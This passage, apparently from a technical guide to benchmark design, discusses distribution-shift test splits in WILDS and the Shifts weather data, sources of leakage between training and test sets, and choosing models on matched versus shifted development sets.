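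The number of training domains matters too. Koh and colleagues trained one model on Amazon reviews of books alone and another on the same number of reviews from four product categories. The four-category model was usually a little more accurate on categories that neither had seen. On garden products, for example, it scored 79.7%, compared with 75.5% for the books-only model. Holding out more domains makes the test more reliable, but it leaves less variety in the training data.

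### Changing two properties at once

The shifted records in the Shifts weather data differ from the training records in both season and climate. A two-by-two grid shows what this leaves out:

| | Seen climates (Tropical, Dry, Mild Temperate) | Unseen climates (Snow, Polar) |
|---|---|---|
| Early period (to 8 April) | training and matched sets; temperature error 1.60 °C | unused |
| Late period (from 14 May) | unused | shifted sets; temperature error 2.60 °C in evaluation |

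The error rises by 1.00 °C from the top left cell to the bottom right. Three effects could contribute to this rise. The season effect is the difference between the two cells on the left. The climate effect is the difference between the two cells in the top row. The interaction is whatever remains, meaning extra error (or a saving) that appears only when both properties change:

1.00 = season effect + climate effect + interaction

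With only two cells filled, the rise in error could be divided in many ways between season, climate and their interaction. If models had an error of 2.30 °C on late records from seen climates and 1.90 °C on early records from unseen ones, the season effect would be 0.70 °C, the climate effect 0.30 °C and the interaction zero. If both errors were instead 1.60 °C, neither shift alone would raise the error, and the whole rise would come from the combination.

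Each case needs a different remedy. A forecasting service whose errors come mainly from the season could wait a few months and retrain on a full year of records. If the errors came from the climate, it would need readings from snowy regions. If they came from the interaction of the two, a full year of readings from familiar climates might not help, and winter readings from snowy regions might not either.

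Filling the grid means testing the same model on different sets of records. The earlier experiment by Malinin and colleagues does not fill it, because they added other months or climates to the training data.

The unused cell at the top right is also worth testing because it contains midwinter at Snow stations, which is probably some of the most unfamiliar weather in the dataset for a model trained on milder climates. To find out how a model handles severe cold, a team would have to use the repartitioning tools or score an existing model on the unused records. The second option requires no new training.

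The combined shift may still be worth testing, because deployment often changes several things together. For example, a company that expands to a new country does so at a later date, with different customers and perhaps different equipment. Koh and colleagues recommend testing models on the combinations that would occur in practice, because the effects of separate shifts may not add up. A benchmark can include these combinations as well as the single-shift cells if the records exist.

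A designer could also train on three of the grid's cells and hold out the fourth, so that the training set includes late records and records from snowy stations, but no late records from snowy stations. Navarro and colleagues describe a similar driving benchmark, LongComp, which classifies scenes by what the car does and what the surrounding traffic does, and holds out some combinations of the two.

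In FMoW-WILDS, the grid is full. The model has to name the type of building or land use in a satellite image, and all five world regions appear in the training set and in both test sets. One can therefore follow each region across the cut in time:

| Region | Accuracy on images before 2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
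| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |

Africa had the second-highest accuracy on the earlier images but by far the lowest on the later ones. A benchmark with only the earlier images would have missed the problem, while one with only the later images would have suggested that the model had never worked in Africa. Including both shows that the low score appears only when the images from Africa are also from the later period.

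Koh and colleagues checked this by training another model on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 or later. Its accuracy in the worst region of the later test set was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the original model. Most of the regional gap therefore disappeared once the training data included recent images. A shortage of African training images is probably not the whole explanation, since Oceania also has very few and kept the highest accuracy. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa differs more from the regions with plenty of data and may have changed more over time. Its images also have a different mix of labels, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.

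Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a dataset on poverty, where the performance gap between urban and rural areas widened in countries that were new to the model. But shifts do not always compound like this. In Amazon reviews, the differences in accuracy between reviewers were about the same whether or not the model had seen those reviewers in training.

### Keeping only the splits that lower scores

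A dataset can usually be partitioned in more ways than a benchmark can include. Koh and colleagues chose their partitions by three criteria. The shift had to cause a clear drop in standard models' performance, be relevant to real use, and offer "potential leverage", meaning that the training data contained enough information for a better method to reduce the drop.

They judge real-world relevance separately for the data, the task with its metric, and the split. Realistic data can be split unrealistically. Nobody building a pedestrian detector would train it only on daytime photographs and then use it at night, because any serious collection would include photographs from both day and night. A split by hospital is realistic because developers collect medical images from a few hospitals and then sell the product to others.

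To give methods a way to handle the shift, WILDS includes several labelled training domains in each dataset for them to compare. Requiring this excludes some real problems. If a hospital suddenly changes how it carries out a procedure, older records may contain nothing that would prepare a model for the change. The Shifts benchmark puts less weight on whether a shift is solvable, since it also tests uncertainty estimates.

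The first criterion is the most open to dispute. Nine of the ten WILDS datasets have scores out of 100, and in these the drops range from 7.2 to 36.2 points. Koh and colleagues also tested shifts that they left out because they found little or no drop:

| Dataset and task | Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K: name the objects in driving photographs | from mixed hours to hours outside daytime | none (rose by 2.6) |
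| BDD100K: same task | from New York to California | 1.0 |
| Amazon: predict star ratings | from 2000–2013 to 2014–2018 | 1.1 at most |
| Yelp: predict star ratings | from 2006–2013 to 2014–2019 | 3.1 at most |
| Yelp: same task | from known to new reviewers | none (rose by 0.6) |

Shifts between product categories on Amazon produced a clear drop for clothing but little for most others. Koh and colleagues also rejected data on police stops in New York, where scores differed widely between groups but not because of a shift. They excluded ENCODE despite its drop because results varied too much between cell types and between training runs, and no single model could fit all the cell types even without a shift.

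One objection is that this way of choosing biases the benchmark. If designers keep only the splits that hurt standard models, those models will look fragile on the benchmark whatever they are like in general. A reader who sees a performance drop on all ten datasets might conclude that distribution shift nearly always causes serious harm. The rejected shifts are evidence against that conclusion, and they involved new years, new users and new places, which are the most ordinary changes a deployed model will meet.

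Selecting splits this way can also make new methods look better than they are. Part of any measured drop is due to chance, such as an unlucky training run or an unusual test domain. Splits that pass the first criterion tend to be ones where chance made the drop larger, so a later method may show a smaller drop without being more robust. WILDS averages results over repeated training runs, which limits the effect of unlucky runs but not of an unusual test domain. An unusual test domain is a particular concern in Camelyon17-WILDS, which has only one test hospital.

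Such a benchmark also can't show whether a method does harm where no remedy is needed. This could well happen, since Koh and colleagues tried three methods designed for distribution shift, and on most of the datasets all three did worse than standard training, even though standard training left plenty of room for improvement. A method could in principle reduce the drop on the chosen splits but lower accuracy on new Yelp reviewers. The matched test sets would catch some of this harm, but they contain no new reviewers or later years.

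The argument for requiring a performance drop is that WILDS exists to help researchers develop better methods. Without a drop, methods have nothing to improve, and all reasonable ones will score about the same. Running ten datasets already takes substantial resources, so it makes sense to use them where methods can differ. The requirement of real-world relevance also keeps designers from searching for whichever odd split lowers performance the most. Koh and colleagues published the rejected shifts with their results, so readers can see what was left out.

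On balance, the criterion is reasonable for a benchmark that compares methods, as long as nobody uses the average drop to estimate how much harm shifts usually cause. Designers can reduce the remaining problems with little effort by choosing the axis for practical reasons before they look at any scores, and by keeping one or two harmless shifts as controls, the way Navarro and colleagues keep their uniform split.

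A shift that is harmless for one task may hurt performance on another. In BDD100K, a model that only had to say whether a photograph contained a car, a bicycle or another type of object did slightly better on photographs taken outside daytime. Other researchers used the same dataset for a harder task, drawing a box around each object, and found that models did worse on those photographs. Koh and colleagues suggest that it is easier to notice a car's tail lights in the dark than to see where the car ends.

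## Preventing leakage between the splits

Leakage occurs when a model gets information during training or selection that it would not have in the situation the test is meant to represent. For example, if a test record has a near-copy in the training set, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it. Leakage usually inflates scores. In a benchmark with two test sets, it also distorts the robustness gap, the difference between the matched and shifted scores.

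A leak can widen or narrow the measured gap between matched and shifted error, depending on which test set it reaches. In the invented example below, a temperature model has an error of 2.0 °C on new matched records and 3.0 °C on new shifted ones, and a leak lowers the error by 0.5 °C on any test set it reaches.

| Where information leaks (invented figures) | Matched error (°C) | Shifted error (°C) | Robustness gap (°C) |
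|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Into the matched test | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Into the shifted test | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Into both | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

A leak into the matched test set makes the model look less robust than it is, and a leak into the shifted test set makes it look more robust. If leakage affects both test sets equally, the gap between their scores is correct but both scores are too good, so a plausible gap is not evidence that the splits are clean.

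Leakage is common in published research. According to DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a documentation page for a data-checking tool, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found 329 affected papers in a survey across 17 scientific fields. They sort the causes into poor separation of training and test data, features the model should not have, and test sets that don't represent the population of interest. In a robustness benchmark, a shifted test set is supposed to differ from the training data, so the third cause applies only if the set doesn't represent the setting it is meant to stand for.

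### Near-copies in the weather data

According to Malinin and colleagues, the weather stations in the Shifts data report about every three hours. The dataset has about 10 million records from 8,000 stations, or one record per station every seven hours on average. The weather and the forecasts used as input features often change little over a few hours, so if a designer assigns individual records to the sets at random, most test records will have a very similar record in the training set.

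The training set contains 83.7% of the records from the matched climates and months. If records were assigned at random, the chance that the records just before and after a test record would both fall outside the training set is 0.163², or less than 3%. About 97% of test records would therefore have at least one training record from the same station a few hours away.

The models don't receive the date or the station's coordinates, but the ground elevation, the usual pressure and the features that hint at the climate together nearly identify the station and time of day. The forecasts for different levels of the atmosphere nearly identify the date. A model could then learn that a certain valley was three degrees colder than forecast at noon, because of fog that the forecasts had missed, and apply the same correction to a test record from that afternoon. A forecaster issuing the forecast that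 morning would not have had the noon error. However, if the valley is always colder than forecast, learning this is legitimate for a service that predicts the weather at known stations.

Nearby stations can also act as near-copies. One of the three forecasting models uses a quarter-degree grid, about 28 km at the equator, so it gives two stations in the same cell much the same forecast.

Malinin and colleagues describe the matched sets by their dates, climates and proportions, but mention no rule for keeping records from the same station or day together. The set sizes suggest that they used none. Without the two artificial rows, the training set and the two matched sets contain 3,740,695 records. The matched evaluation set has 561,105, which is 15% of that total, rounded up. A station has roughly 750 records over these months and a day has about 17,000, so a split by whole stations or days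 would have come this close to 15% only by luck. The nearly identical mix of climates in the three sets also fits a random draw of records. Drawing several hundred whole stations would typically have changed the share of Tropical records by about a percentage point.

Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *TabReD* that the matched data leak. They audited datasets for testing models on tabular data and found that in the matched part of the Shifts weather data, models predict records with the help of later ones. They also note that TabR, which looks up similar training records before each prediction, gains a lot on these data. Such a method would benefit most from near-copies.

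The temperature error of 1.60 °C on the matched set is therefore probably too low, and the 1.00 °C gap between it and the error on the shifted evaluation set is probably too wide. The size of this bias is unknown, but a team could measure it by using the time and location stored with each record to make a stricter matched split, then retraining the same model.

### Grouped splits and duplicates

The usual way to prevent leakage between related records is a grouped split, which puts all the records in a group in the same set. The designer decides what makes records related, such as a shared patient, station or video, and labels each record with its group. They then draw whole groups at random and check that no group appears in two sets. For example, Shifts 2.0 groups its brain scans by patient, and the matched test photographs in the WILDS camera-trap data come from different days than the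 training photographs.

The choice of group affects what the test measures. If a designer groups the weather records by station, the test covers new places in familiar climates, but the training set still contains readings from other stations at the same hours. If the designer groups them by day, the training set still contains readings from the same stations on other days. To prevent both kinds of overlap, the designer can hold out 15% of the stations and 15% of the days, and test only on records from a held-out station on a held-out day. This leaves 2.25% of the records for testing and 72.25% for training. The other 25.5% go unused because each shares either a station or a day with the test set.

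Grouping can also reveal how little independent data there is. Gesture Phase, one of the datasets in the TabReD audit, has 9,873 records of hand movements, but Rubachev and colleagues note that they come from only seven videos of three people. Papers that split these records at random don't measure performance on new people or on new videos of the same people. A split by person would fix this, but it would leave only one or two people to test on, too few for a reliable score.

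When there are few groups, the mix of records in the matched test set can also differ from the mix in the training set. Designers can limit this by drawing groups separately within each category that matters. In the weather data, they would draw 15% of the Tropical stations, 15% of the Dry ones and 15% of the Mild Temperate ones.

Some related records have no shared label, so the designer has to find them by comparing the data. Exact duplicates are easy to find. DataEval lists changes that hide a duplicate image from a byte-by-byte comparison, including cropping, rescaling, recompression, rotation and a change in brightness. A designer can find these near-duplicates by converting each record to a numerical summary, searching for the closest pairs across the sets, and inspecting some of these by hand to decide how close is too close. Similar records can still be unrelated, such as those from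 two different calm, clear days.

When a record appears in both the training and test sets, it is usually better to delete the training copy, because deleting test records changes what the test represents. In a translation test, for example, it would mostly remove stock phrases, which users do type, and make the test harder than real use. Removing repeats within the training set alone doesn't prevent leakage. Malinin and colleagues removed duplicate sentence pairs from their translation training text, but a sentence that remains there once could still appear in a test set.

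### Buffers

Records on either side of a group boundary can be closely related. A split by day puts a reading from 11 p.m. on Monday and one from 2 a.m. on Tuesday in different groups, although the same weather system may have produced both. Discarding the records near the boundary creates a buffer that solves this. The buffer's width should depend on how quickly the relation between records weakens.

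To estimate this, a designer can train a preliminary model and measure ρ(h), the correlation between its errors on two records h days apart. If a test record has one related training record at that distance, the best linear use of it reduces the typical size of the error by a factor of

√(1 − ρ(h)²)

A correlation of 0.8 makes the error 40% smaller, a correlation of 0.3 makes it about 5% smaller, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it only 0.5% smaller. A designer who can accept a distortion of half a percent therefore needs a buffer long enough for the correlation to fall to 0.1. If the correlation decays exponentially, so that ρ(h) = e^(−h/τ), the required width b is

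b = τ · ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3τ

Here τ is the time over which the correlation falls to about 37%. If τ were two days, the buffer would have to be 4.6 days, or five in practice. This is a minimum, because a test record usually has several related records in the training set and a model can combine them.

The calculation uses the model's errors rather than raw temperatures, which stay correlated for months because of the seasons and would make the buffer far too wide. The errors should come from records outside the preliminary model's training set, because a flexible model can fit its training records so closely that their errors show little correlation even when the records are strongly related.

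Specialists in spatial data often plot a variogram, which shows half the average squared difference between pairs of records against the distance between them. The curve rises and then levels off at the distance where records are no longer related. That distance is a reasonable width for the buffer between the splits.

Buffers use up data, especially when the test set consists of many small pieces. The training months in the weather data cover 219 days. Three ten-day test blocks, with a five-day buffer on each side, would use 30 days for testing, discard another 30 and leave 159 for training. Thirty single test days scattered through the period would each need ten buffer days, for a total of 330 days, which is more than the period contains. Long blocks therefore lose fewer days to buffers, although a few of them may not represent the whole season.

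In the canonical weather partition, the 36 unused days between the training period and the shifted evaluation period provide a generous buffer. The shifted evaluation and development sets have no gap between them and meet on 8 July. Snow stations appear in both, so readings taken a few hours apart can end up in different sets. This matters only to teams that train or tune on the shifted development data, and only for a few days around the boundary. Discarding the last five days of the evaluation period would have created a gap and shortened the period by about 9%.

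### The dispute over spatial blocking

Ecologists have argued for years about whether to separate training and test records in space. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict forest biomass in central Africa, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass when they chose test records at random, but it explained almost none when they kept the test records far from the training records.

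In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts and colleagues (2017) used simulations and case studies to compare ways of splitting data. They found that holding out blocks was nearly always more appropriate than a random split for judging predictions on new data. They also warned that a block can contain conditions that occur nowhere else. Holding out such a block forces the model to extrapolate, so the measured error may be too high for anyone who only wants to predict between known points.

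Wadoux and colleagues (2021) take this objection much further in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. In a numerical experiment on biomass maps, they found that random splits estimated a map's accuracy with less bias than spatially blocked ones. When the sample points were strongly clustered, random splits did poorly, but blocked splits did even worse. They recommend drawing test locations by probability sampling from the whole mapped area, which gives an unbiased estimate without blocking.

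These results are compatible because the studies cover different uses. If sample points are spread evenly over a region and the aim is to map that region, most places on the map are close to a sample. The model will have nearby records when people use it, so having them during the test isn't leakage. Blocking would remove them and make the test harder than the actual task. But if the aim is to predict biomass in a forest that nobody has surveyed, a random split gives the model nearby records that it won't have there.

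To check which case applies, a designer can measure the distance to the nearest training record from each test record and from each place where people will use the model. If the distances from the test records are much shorter, the score will probably be too optimistic, and if they are much longer, it will probably be too pessimistic.

For the weather data, different uses call for different splits:

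| Use of the model | Suitable test records |
|---|---|
| Fill in missing readings at known stations | single records at random |
| Estimate temperatures at new places in familiar climates | whole stations |
| Forecast the weather at known stations | whole blocks of time, with buffers |
| Forecast the weather at new places | new stations in new blocks of time |
| Forecast the weather in unfamiliar climates | whole climates, also in new blocks of time |

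A random matched split of the Shifts data would be suitable for filling gaps in old weather records, but not for any forecast by the forecasting service that the data came from.

Matched splits are also harder to build for forecasting. A real forecast concerns a time after the training data, but later records usually come from a different season and so no longer fully match. Taking test blocks from within the training period is a compromise. Buffers around the blocks keep the model from using readings from the same storm, but it still trains on later months and may pick up slow changes such as sensor drift. This remaining leak is probably small for seven months of weather records.

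When a score falls after a switch from a random split to a chronological one, part of the fall is due to real change over time rather than leakage. Rubachev and colleagues split eight datasets both ways and found that the training and test records differed more under the chronological split, in both their most important features and their targets. To isolate the leakage, a designer should compare a random split with a blocked one over the same months.

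### Features and preprocessing

Even a perfect division of the records doesn't prevent leakage through the features. In SGEMM GPU kernel performance, a dataset in the TabReD audit, the task is to predict how long a graphics chip takes to multiply two matrices. The data include four measured times for each setting, and Rubachev and colleagues found that three of them remained among the input features when the fourth was the target. With those three included, all the other features had zero importance in a random forest (a common model built from many decision trees). When a few features make all the others useless, designers should look closely at them.

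DataEval describes a less obvious case in images from military sensors. The display draws a marker on the image once an operator has fixed on a target, so a model can learn to detect the marker instead of the target. No general test can identify such features, because identifying them requires knowing how the data were produced and what information will be available when the model is in use.

Several features in the Shifts weather data contain the temperature or rainfall at the "next horizon", a later time than the one the model has to predict. This is probably not leakage, because the values are forecasts rather than measurements, and a weather service would have them in advance. Malinin and colleagues also recorded the features while Yandex's own models were making live forecasts. This is a good safeguard, because a team that reconstructs features from an archive later may pick up corrected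 values that nobody had at the time.

Preprocessing can leak information between the splits if designers fit it on all the records. For example, a quantile transform replaces each value with its rank among the values used to fit it. If designers fit it on the training records alone, every shifted temperature reading above the training maximum gets the same top rank. If they include the shifted records, those readings get different ranks, and the model can tell them apart. This makes the shifted test easier than real use, where the unfamiliar records aren't available when designers fit the transform. Designers can prevent this by splitting the data first, fitting each preprocessing step on the training set alone, and applying it unchanged to the other sets.

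The same rule applies to filling in missing values and to compressing or selecting features. Copying rare records to balance the classes before the split is especially risky, because copies of the same record can end up in both partitions.

It is unclear whether the Shifts weather data follow this rule everywhere. Yandex Research states that the features were "standardized" but doesn't specify which records it used. The word may refer only to units, since some temperatures in the data are in kelvin and others in degrees Celsius. Rescaling would hardly affect the main baseline models anyway, because their decision trees depend only on the order of the values. Malinin and colleagues also chose the 123 features partly by their importance for Yandex's forecasts. If the earlier research on importance included the test months, a little information about them entered the benchmark, but the effect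 on a dataset of this size is probably negligible.

Scores also leak information if a team repeatedly tests models on the evaluation set and keeps the best one. DataEval recommends limiting the number of evaluations and replacing the test set from time to time. Checking the data can't reveal this kind of leak, so benchmark organisers need to record how often each team submits.

### Eleven leaky datasets

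The TabReD audit gives some idea of how often leakage gets into standard benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from academic collections and found leaks in 11. The causes of five of them cover most of the problems above:

| Dataset | Records | Cause of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing Demand | 17,379 | a random split puts records from nearby times in the training set |
| Facebook Comments Volume | 197,080 | the same items appear at several points in time |
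| Gesture Phase | 9,873 | the same videos appear in training and test |
| SGEMM GPU kernel performance | 241,600 | other measurements of the target remain among the features |
| Shifts Weather, matched part | 397,099 | models use later records to predict earlier ones |

The other six are eye movements, visualizing soil, sulfur, artificial-characters, compass and electricity. In four of the five cases in the table, the data are usable but the split is faulty. But a better split is often impossible because the published dataset lacks the necessary information. Of the datasets without other problems, 53 may change over time and so need a chronological split, but only 15 include the dates needed to make one. Designers can prevent this by publishing dates and group labels with the data, even if the models don't use them.

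Automatic selection seems to make leaks more likely. Two of the audited collections were built largely by filtering datasets on properties such as size and the scores of simple models. One had leaks in 7 of its 44 datasets and the other in 3 of 36. TableShift, a collection built around distribution shifts, had none in 15. These numbers are small, but automatic filters are poorly suited to finding leaks because a leaky dataset can have a sensible size and produce good scores.

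Rubachev and colleagues had already reported a few of these leaks in a 2024 paper on TabR, but papers continue to use the affected datasets because machine learning has no common procedure for withdrawing them. Leaks also persist when a benchmark is reused for a different purpose. The Shifts designers intended the matched weather records for comparison with the shifted ones, but later papers used the matched records alone as an ordinary test dataset, where the leak affects the only score.

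### Pretraining on the unseen period

All these remedies assume that the model learns only from the benchmark's training set. Many current models are first pretrained on large collections of other data, which may include the period or region that the benchmark treats as new. If so, their scores on the shifted partition will be too good.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) studied leakage in forecasting in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. Time series foundation models train on many series, such as electricity use or road traffic, and then forecast series that were supposedly absent from their training data. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 such models, published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Only these datasets could support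 a fair comparison of all the models on unseen data.

Overlaps between training and test data are hard to detect because people often change datasets when they copy them. The model Chronos trained on solar power data from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark, tests models on only the Alabama data, averaged over intervals from ten minutes to a week. A search for identical records would find no match for most of these versions, although they describe the same power output. Matching datasets by name is also unreliable. The same electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in some collections and "ECL" in another, while two datasets with the same name contain journeys by different taxi companies, Uber and Lyft.

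Removing every copy would not prevent all leakage, because other series from the same period can contain information about the test data. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro journeys without training on any metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when that data continued through the test period. The model had presumably learned from the other forms of transport which days were busy, though some of the improvement may also have come from having more training data.

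Meyer and colleagues then tested a case where the related series made up only a small part of the training data. They trained two versions of a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices from several countries but not the American S&P 500. In one version the indices ended in December 2019, before the Covid crash, and in the other they continued to December 2020. The extension added about 1,600 observations to a training set of over 205,000. Both versions forecast the S&P 500 through 2020.

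| Period of the forecast | Mean absolute error, indices to 2019 | Mean absolute error, indices to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 May 2020 | about 217 | about 190 |
| Rest of the period | 108.7 | 108.3 |

The version that had seen the crash elsewhere did about 12% better during the crash and no better afterwards, as one would expect from leakage. Meyer and colleagues overstate the results by calling them "unambiguous". This version won in eight of ten training runs, but two equally good versions would produce a result at least that lopsided about 11% of the time, and the experiment covers only one crash. Meyer and colleagues expect larger models to be more susceptible, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the effect in them.

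This kind of overlap affects the Shifts weather data. The shifted evaluation set covers May to July 2019 in snowy and polar climates. If a weather model were pretrained on global archives up to 2020, its training data would include that season and those climates, even if its developers had removed every Shifts record. Similarly, the WILDS satellite test treats images from 2016 onwards as new, but a recent satellite archive used for pretraining probably includes those years and perhaps the same places.

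To prevent leakage, Meyer and colleagues propose that developers should be free to pretrain on any data, since nobody can reliably enforce a ban, and that benchmark designers should supply test data that no model could have seen. They also propose that all test records should be later than the latest training record of any model in the comparison. If one model's training data end in March and another's in June, the test data for both have to start after June.

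These requirements work well for forecasting, but they are hard to reconcile with a canonical partition. A fixed test set from 2019 fails them as soon as someone pretrains on data from 2019. Later dates also don't make a region new, since a model trained on polar stations already knows the climate behind next year's polar readings. And a matched set from the training months can't satisfy the date requirement. To measure a gap between climates, a designer would have to collect records from both familiar and unfamiliar climates after the cut-off and know which climates each model had seen.

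Where this is impractical, a team can train the same kind of model from scratch on the canonical training set. Its scores would at least have a clear meaning, although comparing them with a pretrained model's scores would not isolate leakage, since pretraining also teaches useful general patterns. Private test data, such as the Lausanne brain scans, prevent direct copying, but a model may still have seen similar scans from the same hospital.

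### Why a drop after the cut-off date is weak evidence

Developers of large language models often don't publish their training data, so researchers use test scores to look for signs that it overlaps with the test questions. A common method is to compare a model's scores on questions dated before and after its training cut-off. If the model does much worse on the later questions, researchers often conclude that it had seen the earlier ones in training.

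Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show in *Test of Time* that this sign depends heavily on how the questions are written. They took fill-in-the-blank questions directly from the source materials and had a language model write new questions from the same materials. Scores on the two sets followed very different patterns over time. They also had a language model rewrite the questions in existing benchmarks that showed a clear drop after the cut-off, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For the same models, the drop disappeared.

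The lack of a drop therefore doesn't show that a test is free of leakage. An earlier version of the paper, *Test of Time* (2025), traced which training data influenced the models' answers. Questions written by a language model produced no drop, even for papers that had provably been in the training data. This may be because rewriting removes the exact wording a model has memorised but leaves the knowledge it gained from the text.

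A drop doesn't prove leakage either, particularly in a benchmark with a shift in time. Later records may be harder than earlier ones, or may differ in other ways that would lower any model's score, and the shifted split is supposed to measure that effect. The researchers recommend checking any such pattern against other methods of detecting overlap, and reporting how much a model's score varies when problems are reworded without changing their substance.

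## Selecting models with matched and shifted development sets

A team that trains a weather model usually ends up with dozens of versions, which differ in their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or in how long they trained. Which version it submits to the final test can depend on whether it compares them on matched development data, shifted development data or both. Suppose version A has a temperature error of 1.55 °C on matched data and 2.50 °C on shifted data, while version B has errors of 1.65 °C and 2.30 °C. The team would choose A if it used only the matched data, but B if it used only the shifted data or averaged the two errors equally, since B's average is 0.05 °C lower.

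The choice of development set depends on what data the developer has and what data the model will meet in deployment. Matched selection suits a developer who has records only from familiar settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, note that it assumes similar training and test distributions. Shifted selection suits a developer who has labelled records from some unfamiliar setting, though not from the one where the model will run. *OoD-Bench* (2021) states that this method assumes models that do well on the shifted development set will also do well on the shifted test set. Using both makes sense when deployment will mix familiar and unfamiliar records. The Shifts weather data suit this option because the development and evaluation sets each contain about equal numbers of matched and shifted records.

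For model selection, the development set only has to rank the versions correctly. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) points out that deployment can be much harder than development without causing a bad choice, as long as the same version is best in both. Matched data can give the wrong ranking when a version relies on a pattern that holds only in the training domains. For example, a model may recognise an animal partly by the background that a familiar camera always shows, which raises its accuracy on matched photographs but lowers it on photographs from a new camera. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) identifies such patterns as a major reason versions with high matched accuracy can do badly on the test domain.

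### The same kind of shift in other domains

For their shifted development sets, Koh and colleagues chose a shift "similar to, but distinct from" the one in the test set. In their camera-trap data, for example, the shifted development set uses separate cameras.

The development shift should be of the same kind as the test shift because a model that copes well with one kind may cope badly with another. If the shifted development set were made by blurring photographs from the training cameras, the version that handled blur best might not be the one that handles new backgrounds best. The development and test domains should differ because a team could otherwise tune its model to the test cameras, and the final score would no longer measure performance on new cameras. The Shifts weather data only partly meet this second condition, since Snow stations appear in both shifted sets.

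Developers who have labelled records from an unfamiliar setting should often train on them, but they then need another way to find out how the model handles unfamiliar records. A reasonable compromise is to use the extra records for model selection first and for training afterwards.

### DomainBed and WILDS

The two best-known comparisons of matched and shifted selection reached different conclusions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each with three to six domains. They held out one domain at a time for testing, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each of nine training methods. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

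For matched selection, they set aside 20% of the images in each training domain and pooled them. Their alternative was leave-one-domain-out selection, which creates a shift inside the training data. For each setting, they trained a model without one of the training domains, scored it on that domain, and repeated this for every training domain. They then retrained the setting with the best average on all the training domains. For comparison, they also selected on held-out images from the test domain itself, which researchers call oracle selection. The table gives the test accuracy of standard training:

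| Selection method | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Matched selection had the higher average for all nine training methods. For standard training, its lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8 without Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes between domains. Colored MNIST has only two domains available for training, so leaving one out for model selection means training on a single domain. *OoD-Bench* gives this loss of training data as a reason not to leave a domain out when there are few domains.

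Koh and colleagues compared matched selection with selection on a fixed shifted development set, using standard training on six WILDS datasets. These are the scores on the shifted test:

| Dataset | Selected on matched data | Selected on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (macro F1) | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Tumour images (accuracy) | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| Satellite images (worst-region accuracy) | 31.9 | 32.8 |
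| Poverty maps (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon reviews (10th-percentile accuracy) | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Code completion (accuracy) | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Shifted selection was never worse, but the evidence that it was better is weak. Each of the three gains is less than twice its standard error, as estimated from the spread across training runs. Shifted selection also reduced accuracy on matched data from 98.7% to 93.2% for the tumour images.

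Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement. WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, while DomainBed datasets have only a few, which can differ as much as cartoons and photographs. The oddities of any one camera largely average out across 32 development cameras, but with three training domains the result can depend on a single unusual one. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, describes leave-one-domain-out selection as unstable for this reason. This doesn't explain every result, though, because the largest gain in WILDS came from the tumour images, which cover only five hospitals.

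Koh and colleagues also mention differences in procedure, which may matter as much. In leave-one-domain-out selection, each setting is evaluated using models trained on fewer domains than the final model, and the best setting for two domains may not be the best for three. A fixed shifted development set avoids this problem because it is used to evaluate models trained on the full training set.

Having many domains doesn't guarantee a reliable choice either. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found only a weak correlation between development and test scores on the camera-trap data. Koh and colleagues tried five training methods on these data. Standard training did best on the shifted development set, with a macro F1 of 37.4, followed by CORAL, a method that makes a model's internal features similar across domains, with 37.0. On the shifted test set, CORAL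 led by 32.8 to 31.0. The other three methods ranked in the same order on both sets. Choosing by development score would therefore have ruled out the three weaker methods but selected the second-best one.

### Newer evidence

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that combines matched and leave-one-domain-out scores. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 settings with the best matched scores, then picks the one with the best leave-one-domain-out result, calculated as the mean score minus the standard deviation across the left-out domains. Zaveri designed the rule on two image datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others, TerraIncognita (four camera-trap locations) and SVIRO (ten car interiors).

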